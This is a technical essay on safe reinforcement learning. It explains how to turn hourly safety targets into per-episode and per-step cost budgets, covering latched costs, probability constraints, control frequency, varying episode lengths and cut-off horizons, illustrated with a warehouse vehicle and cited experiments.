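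Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, restore the property by adding a binary variable $b_t$ to the state. It starts at 1 if the first state is safe, and afterwards follows the rule

$$b_{t+1} = b_t \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{the state at step } t+1 \text{ is safe}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A single unsafe state sets the flag to 0, and no later state can bring it back to 1. The probability of a clean episode is then the expected value of the flag at the end. For an episode that starts safely, the latched cost is the drop $b_t - b_{t+1}$, and the drops add up to 0 in a clean episode and 1 in any other. For a neural network, the flag is one more input.

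Leaving the flag out can distort cost predictions early in training. The half-trained policy of the previous section had a violation in 95% of its six-minute episodes, or about 30 violations an hour. By the halfway point, 78% of episodes have already had a violation. In an episode that is still clean, the expected latched cost of the second half is 0.78. Without the flag, the algorithm predicts the average over all episodes, 0.17, which underestimates the expected cost in a clean episode by a factor of more than four. Near the target rate, almost every episode is clean and the error nearly disappears.

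The policy must remember more about the episode when the requirements are more complex. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses a flag with three values for tasks in which the system must both reach a target and stay safe. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that an episode's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. That total depends on the whole history, so the policy can use information about the trajectory besides the current state. With a budget of zero and a cost of 1 at each violating step, the constraint limits the probability of any violation.

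### What happens after the first violation

Under a latched cost, violations after the first add nothing to the episode's cost. If the illustrative vehicle enters someone's space in the first minute, it can pass arbitrarily close to people for the remaining five without further penalty. A policy that has the flag as an input can therefore learn to drive cautiously until the first violation and recklessly afterward.

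The optimal policy may even commit the first violation on purpose. Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under a limit on the probability of violation can be "controversial". If every safe action takes a lot of time or energy, the best policy may favour actions that are likely to break the safety requirement. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to minimising operating cost over all runs, including unsafe ones, which favours unsafe runs with low operating cost. They propose minimising the operating cost of the safe runs only, since the battery use of a quadcopter that crashed, for example, doesn't matter. This again requires an enlarged state.

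Deliberate violations can add little reward if the vehicle meets its target. They can occur in at most one episode in ten million, so they can raise the average reward by at most a ten-millionth of the largest possible difference in reward between two episodes. The problem is more serious during training, when violations are frequent and much of the simulated time comes after the first one. An engineer could hold the flag at "no violation yet" on the real vehicle, so that it always acts as if no violation had occurred. But the network would never have trained on the moments just after a violation with that flag setting, so its behaviour would be hard to predict. It seems safer to add a separate, smaller penalty for every violating step, which keeps some incentive to back away.

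A latched cost also gives the training algorithm little to learn from. A violation of one step and a violation of a minute both cost 1, so the algorithm isn't rewarded for shortening a violation. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) addresses this by counting violations differently in training and in checking. The method requires an episode's cost to be zero with at least a stated probability. During training, it adds up the cost of all violating steps, because this gives a "more fine-grained learning signal" than a yes or a no. To check a policy, the method runs it repeatedly, records only whether each episode was free of violations, and updates a probability distribution over the true success rate until it reaches the required confidence.

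Counting violating steps doesn't make violations less rare. At the target rate, the simulator would produce one episode with a violation per million hours of simulated driving, whichever of the three signals it used. The count adds information only about that episode, not the other ten million.

### Ending the episode instead

A simulator can also assign a cost of 1 at the first violation and end the episode. The total is again 0 or 1, so its expected value is $\delta$, and the simulator needs no flag because no steps follow the violation. It also avoids simulating driving that wouldn't affect the cost.

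Stopping early also simplifies the estimate of the hourly rate. If the rate is constant, an episode that ends at the first violation or after $T$ hours lasts $(1-e^{-\lambda T})/\lambda = \delta/\lambda$ hours on average. Dividing the fraction of episodes with a violation by the average episode length therefore gives $\lambda$ exactly, without a logarithm. For the half-trained policy, episodes would last 1.9 minutes on average, and 0.95 violations per 1.9 minutes is 30 an hour.

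However, stopping the episode at a violation changes the reward as well as the cost. If the vehicle earns a point for every pallet it delivers, a violation loses it the points for all later deliveries, which acts as an extra penalty of unknown size. If it loses a point for every second a delivery takes, a violation ends those losses, so a policy that is far behind schedule gains by driving at someone. A latched cost with a flag doesn't change the reward. Stopping also prevents the simulator from measuring dwell time or repeat violations, and the policy gets no practice in backing away from a person, which it will need if it ever makes a mistake in a real warehouse.

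### Limiting the probability directly

It is also possible to leave out the cost signal and write the requirement itself as the constraint. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require that

$$\Pr(\text{every state of the episode is safe}) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Training usually proceeds by estimating a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters most improves some quantity. For a sum of costs there is a standard formula. Chen and colleagues derive one for the probability of a safe episode. In the simplest version, each sampled episode contributes the term

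$$G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $G$ is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. An episode with one unsafe step therefore contributes nothing to this part of the update, even if its first thousand steps were exemplary. Their second version multiplies each step's term by an estimate of the probability of staying safe from then on. Steps before the first violation now count, while those after it still contribute zero. In their navigation experiment, this version converged faster and with less variation between runs.

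The simple version has a further problem when violations are very rare. $G$ is then 1 in almost every episode, and without $G$ the sum above averages to zero, so nearly every sampled episode contributes only noise. Subtracting 1 from $G$ removes that noise without changing the average, but then only episodes with a violation contribute. At the vehicle's target, that is one episode in ten million, so the direct constraint provides as little information as the latched cost.

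Chen and colleagues also give a condition that standard algorithms can handle. An episode in their notation has $T+1$ steps, where $T$ is the number of the last step, not a time in hours. They require the expected fraction of safe steps to be at least

$$1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}.$$

Every policy that satisfies this condition also satisfies the probability constraint, because multiplying the condition by the number of steps gives $\mathbb{E}[K]\le\delta$, the strict count budget from the start of this section. For the illustrative vehicle, the condition limits the average fraction of violating steps to $10^{-7}/7{,}200$, or about $1.4\times10^{-11}$.

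Chen and colleagues also have a bound on the other side. If a policy satisfies the probability constraint, its expected fraction of violating steps is at most $\delta$, since even an episode with a violation can't have more violating steps than steps. In terms of the count,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{N} \le \delta \le \mathbb{E}[K].$$

For the vehicle, a budget of $10^{-7}$ guarantees the target, and meeting the target requires a count below $7.2\times10^{-4}$. An engineer who knows the count but not the dwell time can only narrow $\delta$ down to within this factor of 7,200. Schmid and colleagues note that Boole's inequality is known to be conservative over long horizons. The excess comes from violating steps that occur together, not from the number of steps alone. If rare violations each lasted a single step, the inequality would be almost exact for an episode of any length.

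The strict condition costs performance because it rules out acceptable policies. Chen and colleagues bound the loss. If $P^*$ is the best reward under the probability constraint and $\hat P^*$ the best reward under the strict condition, then

$$\hat P^* \;\le\; P^* \;\le\; \hat P^* + \nu\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\nu$ measures how much reward a slight loosening of the strict condition would gain. (They write it as $\lambda$, which here stands for the hazard rate.) The result assumes a policy class rich enough to represent any behaviour. It looks reassuring for small $\delta$, but $\nu$ itself depends on $\delta$ and may be large when the condition is hard to satisfy.

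In their experiments, the direct constraint worked better than limiting cumulative cost. One experiment used a simulated lunar lander with a speed limit, and the target was for 95% of landings to stay below that speed throughout. Without a constraint, 84.3% did. Limiting cumulative cost raised this to 89.0%, and the two versions of the direct constraint reached 93.3% and 95.3%. The table shows their results for two navigation tasks in Safety Gym, averaged over ten training runs.

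| Constraint | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: safety | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 80.6% | 17.7 | 79.9% |
| Cumulative cost | 5.6 | 89.4% | 7.9 | 89.4% |
| Probability | 6.8 | 94.3% | 14.6 | 99.1% |

The difference in return on PointGoal1 is small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 6. The difference on CarGoal1 is more convincing. The methods also used different learning algorithms, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The strict condition guarantees safety for any policy that meets it, but training may not produce such a policy. In the lunar lander experiment, a policy that satisfied the condition for $\delta=0.05$ would have been safe in at least 95% of landings, but the policies trained on cumulative cost were safe in 89%.

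These safety levels also fall far short of those in a functional safety standard. If the vehicle had a violation in 5% of its six-minute episodes, its hazard rate would be 0.51 per hour, about half a million times the target.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) apply probability constraints to real machines in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then transferred them to the hardware without further training. They also bound how far the policy can stray outside the constraint during training, although they acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet all the bound's assumptions. The bound depends on how many episodes the algorithm runs before each update. To estimate $\delta$ to within $10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence, their formula requires nearly $10^{15}$ episodes for a single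 update. A sharper formula would need fewer, but hardly fewer than tens of millions, because violations at the target rate are so rare.

Mestres and colleagues confirm that a suitable cost per step can imply the probability constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. To see why, suppose that policies A and B, averaged over many episodes, spend the same share of their time in each state. Any cost that depends only on the current state then has the same expected total for both. No budget on that total can accept B and reject A, even though A has a violation in every episode and B in one out of a hundred. The policies differ in how their unsafe steps are grouped into episodes, and a cost can reflect that grouping only if the state includes some memory of the episode so far. Once the flag is added to the state, the latched cost and the probability constraint are equivalent.

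### When counting steps is right

Some harm builds up with duration, as with radiation or noise. Suppose the illustrative vehicle has a siren loud enough to damage hearing, and the requirement allows a worker at most 10 seconds of exposure per hour. A six-minute episode may then contain 1 second of exposure, which is a budget of 20 steps. The conversion needs no dwell time because the requirement is already in seconds. Ten bursts of a tenth of a second use up the budget just as one burst of a second does, which is correct because the requirement limits total exposure. A latched cost would be wrong here because it would treat a twentieth of a second and a full six minutes as equally bad. If louder noise does more damage, the cost per step can rise with the volume. Belzner and Wirsing allow for costs that grow with the severity of a violation.

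The choice is less obvious for the separation distance. The vehicle's requirement limits the number of violations, so 2-second and 4-second intrusions into a person's space each count once. But the distance presumably exists to prevent collisions, and if each second inside it carries a small chance of contact, the longer intrusion is about twice as dangerous. If the hourly target originally referred to collisions, an engineer should instead count violating steps and convert them using an estimated chance of contact per second.

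## How the control frequency changes per-step limits and counts

The example vehicle makes 20 decisions a second. If its engineers raise this to 100, the hourly target stays the same, but an unchanged limit on per-step risk becomes five times too loose, and an unchanged limit on the number of violating steps becomes five times too strict. Including the step duration $\Delta t$ in the conversion corrects both errors, but no formula predicts how often the vehicle will break the requirement at the new frequency.

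### The risk of a single step

An engineer may want a limit for each decision, for instance to set up a filter that blocks individual actions. The formula for an episode holds for any stretch of time, so replacing $T$ with $\Delta t$ gives the probability that a violation begins during one step, given none so far:

$$q = 1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t}.$$

An episode has $T/\Delta t$ steps, and the probability of getting through all of them without a violation is

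$$(1-q)^{T/\Delta t} = \left(e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t}\right)^{T/\Delta t} = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The step length cancels, so the episode has the same risk at any control frequency, as long as the engineer recalculates $q$ when the frequency changes.

For the vehicle, a step at 20 Hz lasts 0.05 seconds, or $1.39\times10^{-5}$ hours, which makes $q = 1.39\times10^{-11}$. At 100 Hz, $q = 2.78\times10^{-12}$. If someone raises the control frequency to 100 Hz but keeps the 20 Hz limit, the vehicle takes 360,000 steps an hour, each with a permitted risk of $1.39\times10^{-11}$. That adds up to $5\times10^{-6}$ per hour, five times the target. Both hourly risks lie in the SIL 1 band, so checking against the band would not expose the mistake.

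Single-precision rounding, already a problem for the episode formula, turns $1-q$ into exactly 1. Adding up $\lambda\,\Delta t$ over the steps avoids this.

### Violating steps and violating seconds

The count budget of $4\times10^{-6}$ violating steps per episode is calculated for a control frequency of 20 Hz, where a 2-second violation covers 40 steps. At 100 Hz the same violation covers 200 steps, so the same budget allows one violation per 50 million episodes, or one per five million hours instead of one per million hours.

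The remedy is to multiply the cost of each violating step by $\Delta t$. The total is then the time spent in violation, which is 2 seconds at either frequency, and the budget is $\delta\tau = 2\times10^{-7}$ seconds per episode. (No single violation could be that short. The figure is an average, made up of 2 seconds in one episode and nothing in the other 9,999,999.)

| Illustrative vehicle at its target rate | 20 Hz | 100 Hz |
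|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 7,200 | 36,000 |
| Probability that a violation begins in a given step, $q$ | $1.39\times10^{-11}$ | $2.78\times10^{-12}$ |
| Steps in a 2-second violation | 40 | 200 |
| Budget in violating steps | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ |
| Budget in violating seconds | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Budget for a latched cost | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |

Rescaling the cost can slow training methods that use a penalty weight. If every cost shrinks by a factor of 20, the weight must become 20 times as large to have the same effect. The weight usually grows in proportion to the excess of cost over budget, so it also grows 20 times more slowly. Together, these make the penalty respond 400 times more slowly unless the engineer adjusts the weight's learning rate. Multiplying the cost by $\Delta t/(0.05\text{ s})$ instead leaves training at 20 Hz unchanged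 and still makes the total cost independent of frequency.

The factor of $\Delta t$ belongs only on costs that the environment adds at every step while a condition lasts. A latched cost is 1 per episode at any control frequency, so multiplying it by $\Delta t$ would introduce the frequency dependence that the factor is meant to remove. Multiplying a cost of 1 per new violation by $\Delta t$ would have the same effect.

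Some environments combine costs that are added once per event with costs that are added at every step. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) includes driving tasks in which the vehicle chooses a new action every 0.25 seconds. A collision adds a cost of 10 and ends the episode. Leaving the planned route also adds 10 but does not end the episode, so one second off the route adds 40. If the vehicle chose actions twice as often, the same second would add 80, while a collision would still add 10. The relative costs matter because, in trials where collisions had a higher cost than other unsafe events, the vehicle learned to drive off the road for the lower cost instead of learning to avoid the collision. An engineer who changes the control frequency should therefore rescale the route cost but not the collision cost.

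### The benchmark budget in seconds

The budget of 25 in Safety Gym is a number of steps, so its length in seconds depends on how long a step lasts. By default, *engine.py*, the source file that defines the suite's environments, advances the physics simulation ten times per step, so the budget equals 250 physics steps. The file's default settings don't include the length of a physics step, but MuJoCo, the underlying physics engine, uses 0.002 seconds unless a model file sets another value. With that value, an environment step lasts 0.02 seconds, an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds, and the budget is half a second.

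Researchers do change the step length. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning* used a simulation time step 2.5 times the original in its navigation tasks, to speed up learning, and followed two earlier papers in doing so. If the original is 0.002 seconds and the episode remains at 1,000 steps, the numbers change as follows:

| Physics step | Environment step | Episode of 1,000 steps | Budget of 25 steps |
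|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 s | 0.02 s | 20 s | 0.5 s |
| 0.005 s | 0.05 s | 50 s | 1.25 s |

Suppose a robot takes half a second to cross a hazardous area. With the shorter step, one crossing uses up the budget. With the longer step, the budget covers two and a half crossings. Both rows still permit 180 crossings per hour, because the longer step lengthens the episode by the same factor as it increases the number of crossings allowed. The warehouse vehicle is different because its episode lasts six minutes at any control frequency. A fixed count budget permits the same number of crossings per hour at any control frequency if the episode has a fixed number of steps, but not if it has a fixed duration.

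Published settings rarely help with this. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023), which trained on three Safety Gym tasks, lists its safety constraint only as the number 25. The quantity used as the cost can also vary. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions an earlier algorithm, CAL, whose experiments with speed-limited robots used the robot's speed at each step as the cost, instead of 0 or 1. Multiplying the sum of those speeds by $\Delta t$ gives a distance, which a dwell time cannot convert into a number of violations.

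### Why the risks of single steps do not combine as if independent

The product $(1-q)^{T/\Delta t}$ holds even when steps are not independent, because each factor is the probability of getting through one step without a violation given that all earlier steps were clean, and such conditional probabilities always multiply. The result can be wrong if an engineer replaces $q$ with $p$, the probability that a violation is in progress at a given step, regardless of what happened before. A simulator provides $p$ more readily than $q$, since $p$ is the fraction of steps with a cost of 1.

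For the vehicle at its target rate, $p = \lambda\tau = 5.6\times10^{-10}$, because violations take up 2 seconds in every million hours. Unlike $q$, $p$ does not shrink when the steps get shorter. Adding $p$ over all 7,200 steps of an episode gives $4\times10^{-6}$, which is the expected number of violating steps and 40 times the true $\delta$. The sum rises to $2\times10^{-5}$ at 100 Hz and $2\times10^{-4}$ at 1,000 Hz, although the vehicle is no more dangerous. Combining the per-step survival chances as $1-(1-p)^{T/\Delta t}$ gives almost the same numbers. When shorter steps split one violating step into five, this calculation treats them as five separate chances of a violation, although they all belong to the same one.

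This problem arose earlier in robot motion planning. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) studied how likely a robot is to hit an obstacle anywhere along a planned path when random disturbances push it off course. Most earlier planners computed the collision probability $p_i$ at each waypoint, then either added these probabilities or multiplied the survival probabilities $1 - p_i$. Adding treats collisions at different waypoints as mutually exclusive, and multiplying treats them as independent. Neither assumption is true, because a robot that is off course at one waypoint will probably still be off course at the next.

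Janson and colleagues prove that both methods fail completely as the waypoints multiply. Their disturbances can be of any size, so every point on a fixed path has a collision probability of at least some small $\varepsilon>0$. With $m$ waypoints,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \;\ge\; m\varepsilon \;\to\; \infty, \qquad 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i) \;\ge\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^m \;\to\; 1 .$$

As the number of waypoints increases, the sum of the per-waypoint collision probabilities grows without limit and the product method's estimate approaches a collision probability of 1, whatever the true risk. With enough waypoints, a planner using either method would reject every path. Schmerling and Pavone (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, remark that this is the opposite of what one expects from refining a calculation.

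The errors are already large at ordinary resolutions. Both methods were wrong by hundreds of percent on two example paths with a true collision probability of about 1%, even when they used only a few waypoints. The paths were drawn with 102 and 104 waypoints. Janson and colleagues also ran their planner 400 times on each of several problems, aiming for a risk of 1%, and compared the estimates for the resulting paths. The table gives the averages for two of these problems, and the one in the top row has the same obstacles as the example paths.

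| Robot | True risk (by simulation) | Adding | Multiplying | Multiplying, given that the previous waypoint was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls its velocity, moves in a plane | 1.01% | 22.67% | 20.35% | 2.04% |
| Controls its acceleration, moves in three dimensions | 0.66% | 12.26% | 11.68% | 0.59% |

Multiplying is hardly more accurate than adding. If about a hundred small risks sum to 0.2267, the product formula gives roughly $1-e^{-0.2267}$, or 20.3%, so nearly all of the error remains. The method in the last column uses something closer to $q$, the risk at a waypoint given that the robot was clear at the previous one. It is much more accurate, but it approximates the conditional probabilities with bell curves, and its result in the second row is slightly too low. On the example paths it was wrong by a factor of five or more, and the error seemed to grow steadily with the number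 of waypoints.

A sum over steps can still be useful for ranking. Janson and colleagues expect such estimates to compare two paths well even when the absolute values are far off, and the same should hold for policies if their violations last about equally long. An hourly target, however, is an absolute limit, so a correct ranking doesn't show whether a policy meets it. Janson and colleagues also point out that overestimating the risk may require little extra clearance. With bell-shaped errors, reducing the collision probability from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand takes only about 20% more clearance. A count budget that is 200 times too strict might therefore make the warehouse vehicle keep slightly more clearance in a wide aisle. A narrow aisle may not have that room, and the vehicle would have to take another route or stop. Errors with heavier tails would increase the extra clearance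 needed everywhere.

Their own method simulates complete runs and records whether each one hit anything, so it doesn't have to combine the risks of individual waypoints. A latched cost does the same for a reinforcement learning episode.

### Violations between two checks

Too few checks cause the opposite error, an underestimate of the risk. In the waypoint methods, the estimate leaves out an obstacle that is right beside the path but far from every waypoint. A simulator that computes the cost only once per control step can likewise miss hazards that occur between steps.

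Suppose a violation lasts 0.02 seconds and the vehicle runs at 20 Hz, with a check every 0.05 seconds. If the violation begins at a random moment relative to the checks, the probability that a check falls inside it is

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\Delta t}\right) = \frac{0.02}{0.05} = 0.4 .$$

The simulator misses 60% of such violations. If all violations were this short, a recorded rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour would mean a true rate of $2.5\times10^{-6}$ per hour. At 100 Hz the checks are 0.01 seconds apart, so every violation of this length contains at least one. The recorded rate would then rise by a factor of 2.5 even though the vehicle's behavior had not changed.

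This affects a latched cost but not the average of a cost measured in seconds. The violation adds 0.05 seconds to the total with probability 0.4, so it adds 0.02 seconds on average, which is its true length. Coarse checks can therefore work for a limit on total exposure, such as the siren limit in the previous section, but not for a limit on the number of violations.

The timing of violations may not be random, either. The vehicle changes its action only at the start of a step, so a violation caused by a change of action may always begin, say, 0.01 seconds after a check. If it lasts 0.02 seconds, checks at 20 Hz will never detect it. In principle, training can even favour such behaviour, because it does not penalise violations that occur only between checks.

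Missed violations of the separation distance are probably harmless. A vehicle passing a standing person in a straight line at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in the 0.05 seconds between checks. If the required distance is half a metre, a path that crosses only 10 centimetres of the half-metre circle around the person comes at most 2.5 millimetres too close. Any deeper intrusion lasts long enough for a check to catch it. This reasoning doesn't extend to physical contact, because two hard objects can strike and separate within a few milliseconds.

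An engineer can catch violations between control steps by checking at every physics step and setting the cost to 1 if any of these checks finds a violation. If only the control steps are available, the engineer can add a margin to the required distance instead. Every moment between two checks is within half a step of one of them, and the distance to a person can't change faster than the relative speed of person and vehicle. At a relative speed of 3 metres per second and 20 Hz, 7.5 centimetres of extra distance at every check rules out a violation in between. At 100 Hz, 1.5 centimetres is enough. With the margin, the simulator also records some near misses as violations.

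### Repeated actions and steps of unequal length

A common way to lower the control frequency without touching the simulator is to repeat each action for several steps. Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020), in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call the number of repetitions the persistence, $k$. They show that running a policy this way is equivalent to running it normally in a modified environment, where one step lasts $k$ of the original steps and returns the total reward from all of them. The cost needs the same treatment. If the vehicle repeats each action four times, it makes 5 decisions a second, and a 2-second violation spans 10 decisions. Summing the cost within each decision still gives 40 original steps. Code that passes on only the cost of the last repetition gives 10, and it can also miss a short violation altogether. The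 risk limit per decision, meanwhile, has to use $k\,\Delta t$ as the step length. (Metelli and colleagues also change the discount factor, from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^k$, a correction that belongs with discounting.)

Steps can also vary in length, because real control loops jitter. Safety Gym has an option, off by default, that draws the number of physics steps at random for each environment step. With unequal steps $\Delta t_1, \Delta t_2,\dots$, the per-step probability becomes $1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_i}$. A one-second step of the vehicle has a permitted risk of $2.8\times10^{-10}$, twenty times that of a normal step. The probability of no event over the episode is still $e^{-\lambda T}$, because the exponents add up to the total time when the per-step probabilities of no event are multiplied.

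The cost of a violating step also has to carry that step's own duration:

$$\sum_i v_i\,\Delta t_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if a violation is in progress at step $i$. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, use this weighting for rewards, with discounting on top. One of their experiments shows why an average step length isn't enough. They simulated a robot arm whose steps were meant to last 40 milliseconds but varied randomly, and one step in a hundred took about a second, to imitate a communication failure. The long steps are 1% of all steps but about 20% of the running time. They are also the time in which a vehicle would be driving without fresh decisions, so an unweighted count would give the least weight to the moments when a violation is most likely. De Asis and Sutton's own contribution is to start the discounting one step earlier,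 which makes no difference to an undiscounted sum.

The weighting becomes essential when the policy controls the step length. *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) trains policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it. Its four-legged robot made 16.7 decisions a second while standing still and up to 50 when someone pushed it. If the environment charged a cost of 1 per decision, a 2-second violation would cost about 33 at the lower frequency and 100 at the higher one. A policy could then cut its recorded cost by two thirds by deciding less often during a violation, when fast reactions matter most. *TARC* sums the task reward over all the steps for which the robot holds an action, and a safety cost should be summed the same way.

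### How the frequency affects the policy itself

All of these corrections keep the target at $10^{-6}$ per hour, but the vehicle's actual hazard rate can still change with the control frequency. A policy trained at 100 Hz differs from one trained at 20 Hz and may violate the requirement more or less often.

Faster control allows faster reactions. When a person steps out of a gap between racks, a vehicle controlled at 20 Hz may travel for up to 0.05 seconds before its next decision, covering up to 10 centimetres at 2 metres per second. At 100 Hz, it covers at most 2 centimetres. Metelli and colleagues confirm more generally that repeating actions can only lower the performance of the best possible policy, and that the loss depends on how quickly the environment changes in response to the actions. By this argument, a heavy, slow vehicle gains little from a higher frequency.

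However, training may not find the best policy, and higher frequencies make it harder to find. An action that lasts a hundredth of a second barely changes what happens next, so the algorithm has to distinguish good actions from bad ones by tiny differences. Metelli and colleagues conclude that a higher frequency requires more training data. De Asis and Sutton list earlier findings that, as steps shrink, the estimated value of an action converges to the value of the state, so methods such as Q-learning lose their basis for choosing between actions, and that the variance of policy gradients can become infinite. This is presumably why agents learned faster in the navigation experiments with the lengthened time step.

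Some of the difficulty may come from the algorithms and their analysis rather than from fast control itself. One earlier guarantee on regret, the total reward a learner loses over many episodes compared with the best policy, contains the fourth power of the number of steps per episode. For the vehicle, going from 20 to 100 Hz would multiply that term by 625, even though the episode still lasts six minutes. In *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) prove a regret bound that does not grow as the steps get shorter. It applies, under several further conditions, to systems that move smoothly apart from continuous random noise. The bound can grow exponentially with the duration of the episode, which they show is unavoidable for a guarantee this general. The amount of data and computation can still rise with the frequency. Because the bound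 concerns reward, it doesn't limit the number of violations the learner commits while learning.

The experiments with variable frequency suggest that a high control frequency matters only some of the time. In simulation, the four-legged robot's variable-frequency policy earned practically the same reward as a policy fixed at 50 Hz while making fewer than half as many decisions. It also earned about the same reward on average as a policy fixed at 20 Hz, which is close to its own average frequency, but its results varied far less between training runs. Over five runs, the average reward ranged from 29.7 to 30.6 for the variable policy and from 21.5 to 31.7 for the one fixed at 20 Hz. These are rewards for walking as instructed, and a hazard rate could behave differently. But if five runs with identical settings can differ this much in reward, one run at each frequency is a weak basis for deciding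 which frequency is safer.

A simulator can also exaggerate the benefit of fast control. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the default settings of its driving simulator let a car stop from top speed within 0.1 seconds. A policy that decides every 0.05 seconds would look very safe under those settings, because it could brake at the last moment in almost any encounter. The paper's experiments instead limited braking to 6.5 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 1.5 seconds to stop. With realistic brakes, the vehicle has to recognise danger well before the last few control steps, and the difference between 20 and 100 Hz matters much less.

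## Episode length, cut-off horizons and discounting

A cost budget applies to one episode, so the hourly rate it permits depends on how long an episode lasts. For the illustrative vehicle, a limit of $\delta = 10^{-7}$ permits $10^{-6}$ violations per hour if episodes last six minutes. If they last 60 seconds, it permits $6\times10^{-6}$, because an hour then holds 60 episodes instead of 10. An engineer who shortens the training episodes to 60 seconds has to lower the budget to

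$$\delta = \lambda T = 10^{-6}\times\tfrac{1}{60} = 1.67\times10^{-8}.$$

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) points out a benefit of training on short episodes, which is that frequent resets expose an agent to more varied situations. The warehouse vehicle works whole shifts, so its six-minute episode length is a training choice and could as well be one minute or an hour. Rescaling the budget to match the episode length is enough if the hazard rate is constant, nothing important happens at the cut-off and the algorithm sums costs without discounting. In practice, one or more of these conditions often fails.

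### Episodes of different lengths

Many tasks end when the job is done, so their episodes vary in length. The hourly rate is then total violations divided by total hours. Averaging the rates of the separate episodes gives a different and usually meaningless number. For example, if the vehicle has one violation in a one-minute episode and none in a 59-minute episode, its rate is 1 per hour, but the episodes' rates of 60 and 0 per hour average 30.

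The error is worse if episodes end at the first violation, because the episodes with a violation are then also the short ones. At 20 Hz, a violation at the first control step gives that episode a rate of 72,000 per hour. For the half-trained policy from earlier, which has 30 violations an hour, the average of the per-episode rates over many episodes is about 233 per hour at 20 Hz and 281 at 100 Hz, and it would grow without limit as the steps got shorter.

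Dividing totals avoids this, as it did for episodes of equal length that stop at the first violation. It works even if every episode has its own time limit $T_i$, because the expected violations in each episode are still $\lambda$ times its expected hours:

$$\frac{\text{expected violations}}{\text{expected hours}} = \frac{\sum_i \left(1-e^{-\lambda T_i}\right)}{\sum_i \left(1-e^{-\lambda T_i}\right)/\lambda} = \lambda .$$

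The total hours must include only time in which a violation would have been counted. If episodes continue after a violation but the simulator records only the first one, the engineer should leave out the hours after it. Episodes must also not tend to end just before a violation. A human supervisor who aborts a run whenever the vehicle heads for somebody adds hours to the total while preventing the violations that would have been counted.

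A budget for episodes of varying length can use the average length, much as aviation uses the average duration of a flight. But the policy may influence that average. Suppose an episode ends when the vehicle delivers its pallet, and training cuts the delivery time from six minutes to three. The old budget of $10^{-7}$ per episode now permits $2\times10^{-6}$ violations per hour. It is safer to build the allowance into the cost. If the vehicle gets a credit of $\lambda\,\Delta t$ at every step and pays 1 for each violation, an expected total of at most zero means that

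$$\mathbb{E}[\text{violations}] \le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{hours}],$$

whatever the episodes' lengths. Mestres and colleagues use a cost of this form, although they designed it for episodes of fixed length: a safe step costs $-\delta/N$, an unsafe step costs $1-\delta/N$, and the limit is zero. The drawback is that a vehicle can earn credit by dawdling.

### What a cut-off hides

Hazards that appear only late in a mission never occur in short episodes that all start from the same fresh state. The step counter that wrapped after 55 minutes was one example, and hardware can cause the same problem. Suppose the illustrative vehicle's brakes warm up over the first hour of a shift, and its hazard rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour in that hour and $10^{-5}$ per hour afterwards. Six-minute episodes with cold brakes would give a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, a tenth of the target. The average over an eight-hour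 shift is $8.8\times10^{-6}$ per hour, nearly nine times the target.

Simulating whole shifts would reveal this, as it would with the counter, but with fewer resets and less variety. A shift has 576,000 steps at 20 Hz, and its budget would be $8\times10^{-6}$. The engineer can also keep the episodes short but start each one at a random moment of the shift, with the brake temperature, battery charge and software state for that moment. This gives the right average as long as the engineer knows which quantities change over a shift, but it would have missed the counter, which nobody would have thought to randomise.

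A cut-off also hides harm that is already unavoidable but has not happened yet. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan et al., 2021) illustrates unavoidable harm with a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared and is approaching a fixed obstacle. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, so from 8 metres away it will collide whatever the policy does. If the episode ends before the collision, its recorded cost is zero.

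This measurement error is small for the warehouse vehicle, and an engineer could correct for it by hand. The vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second when a heavy load limits its braking to 1 metre per second squared. If every violation became unavoidable 2 seconds before it began, a six-minute episode that started safely would miss 0.6% of violations, and a 60-second episode would miss 3.3%.

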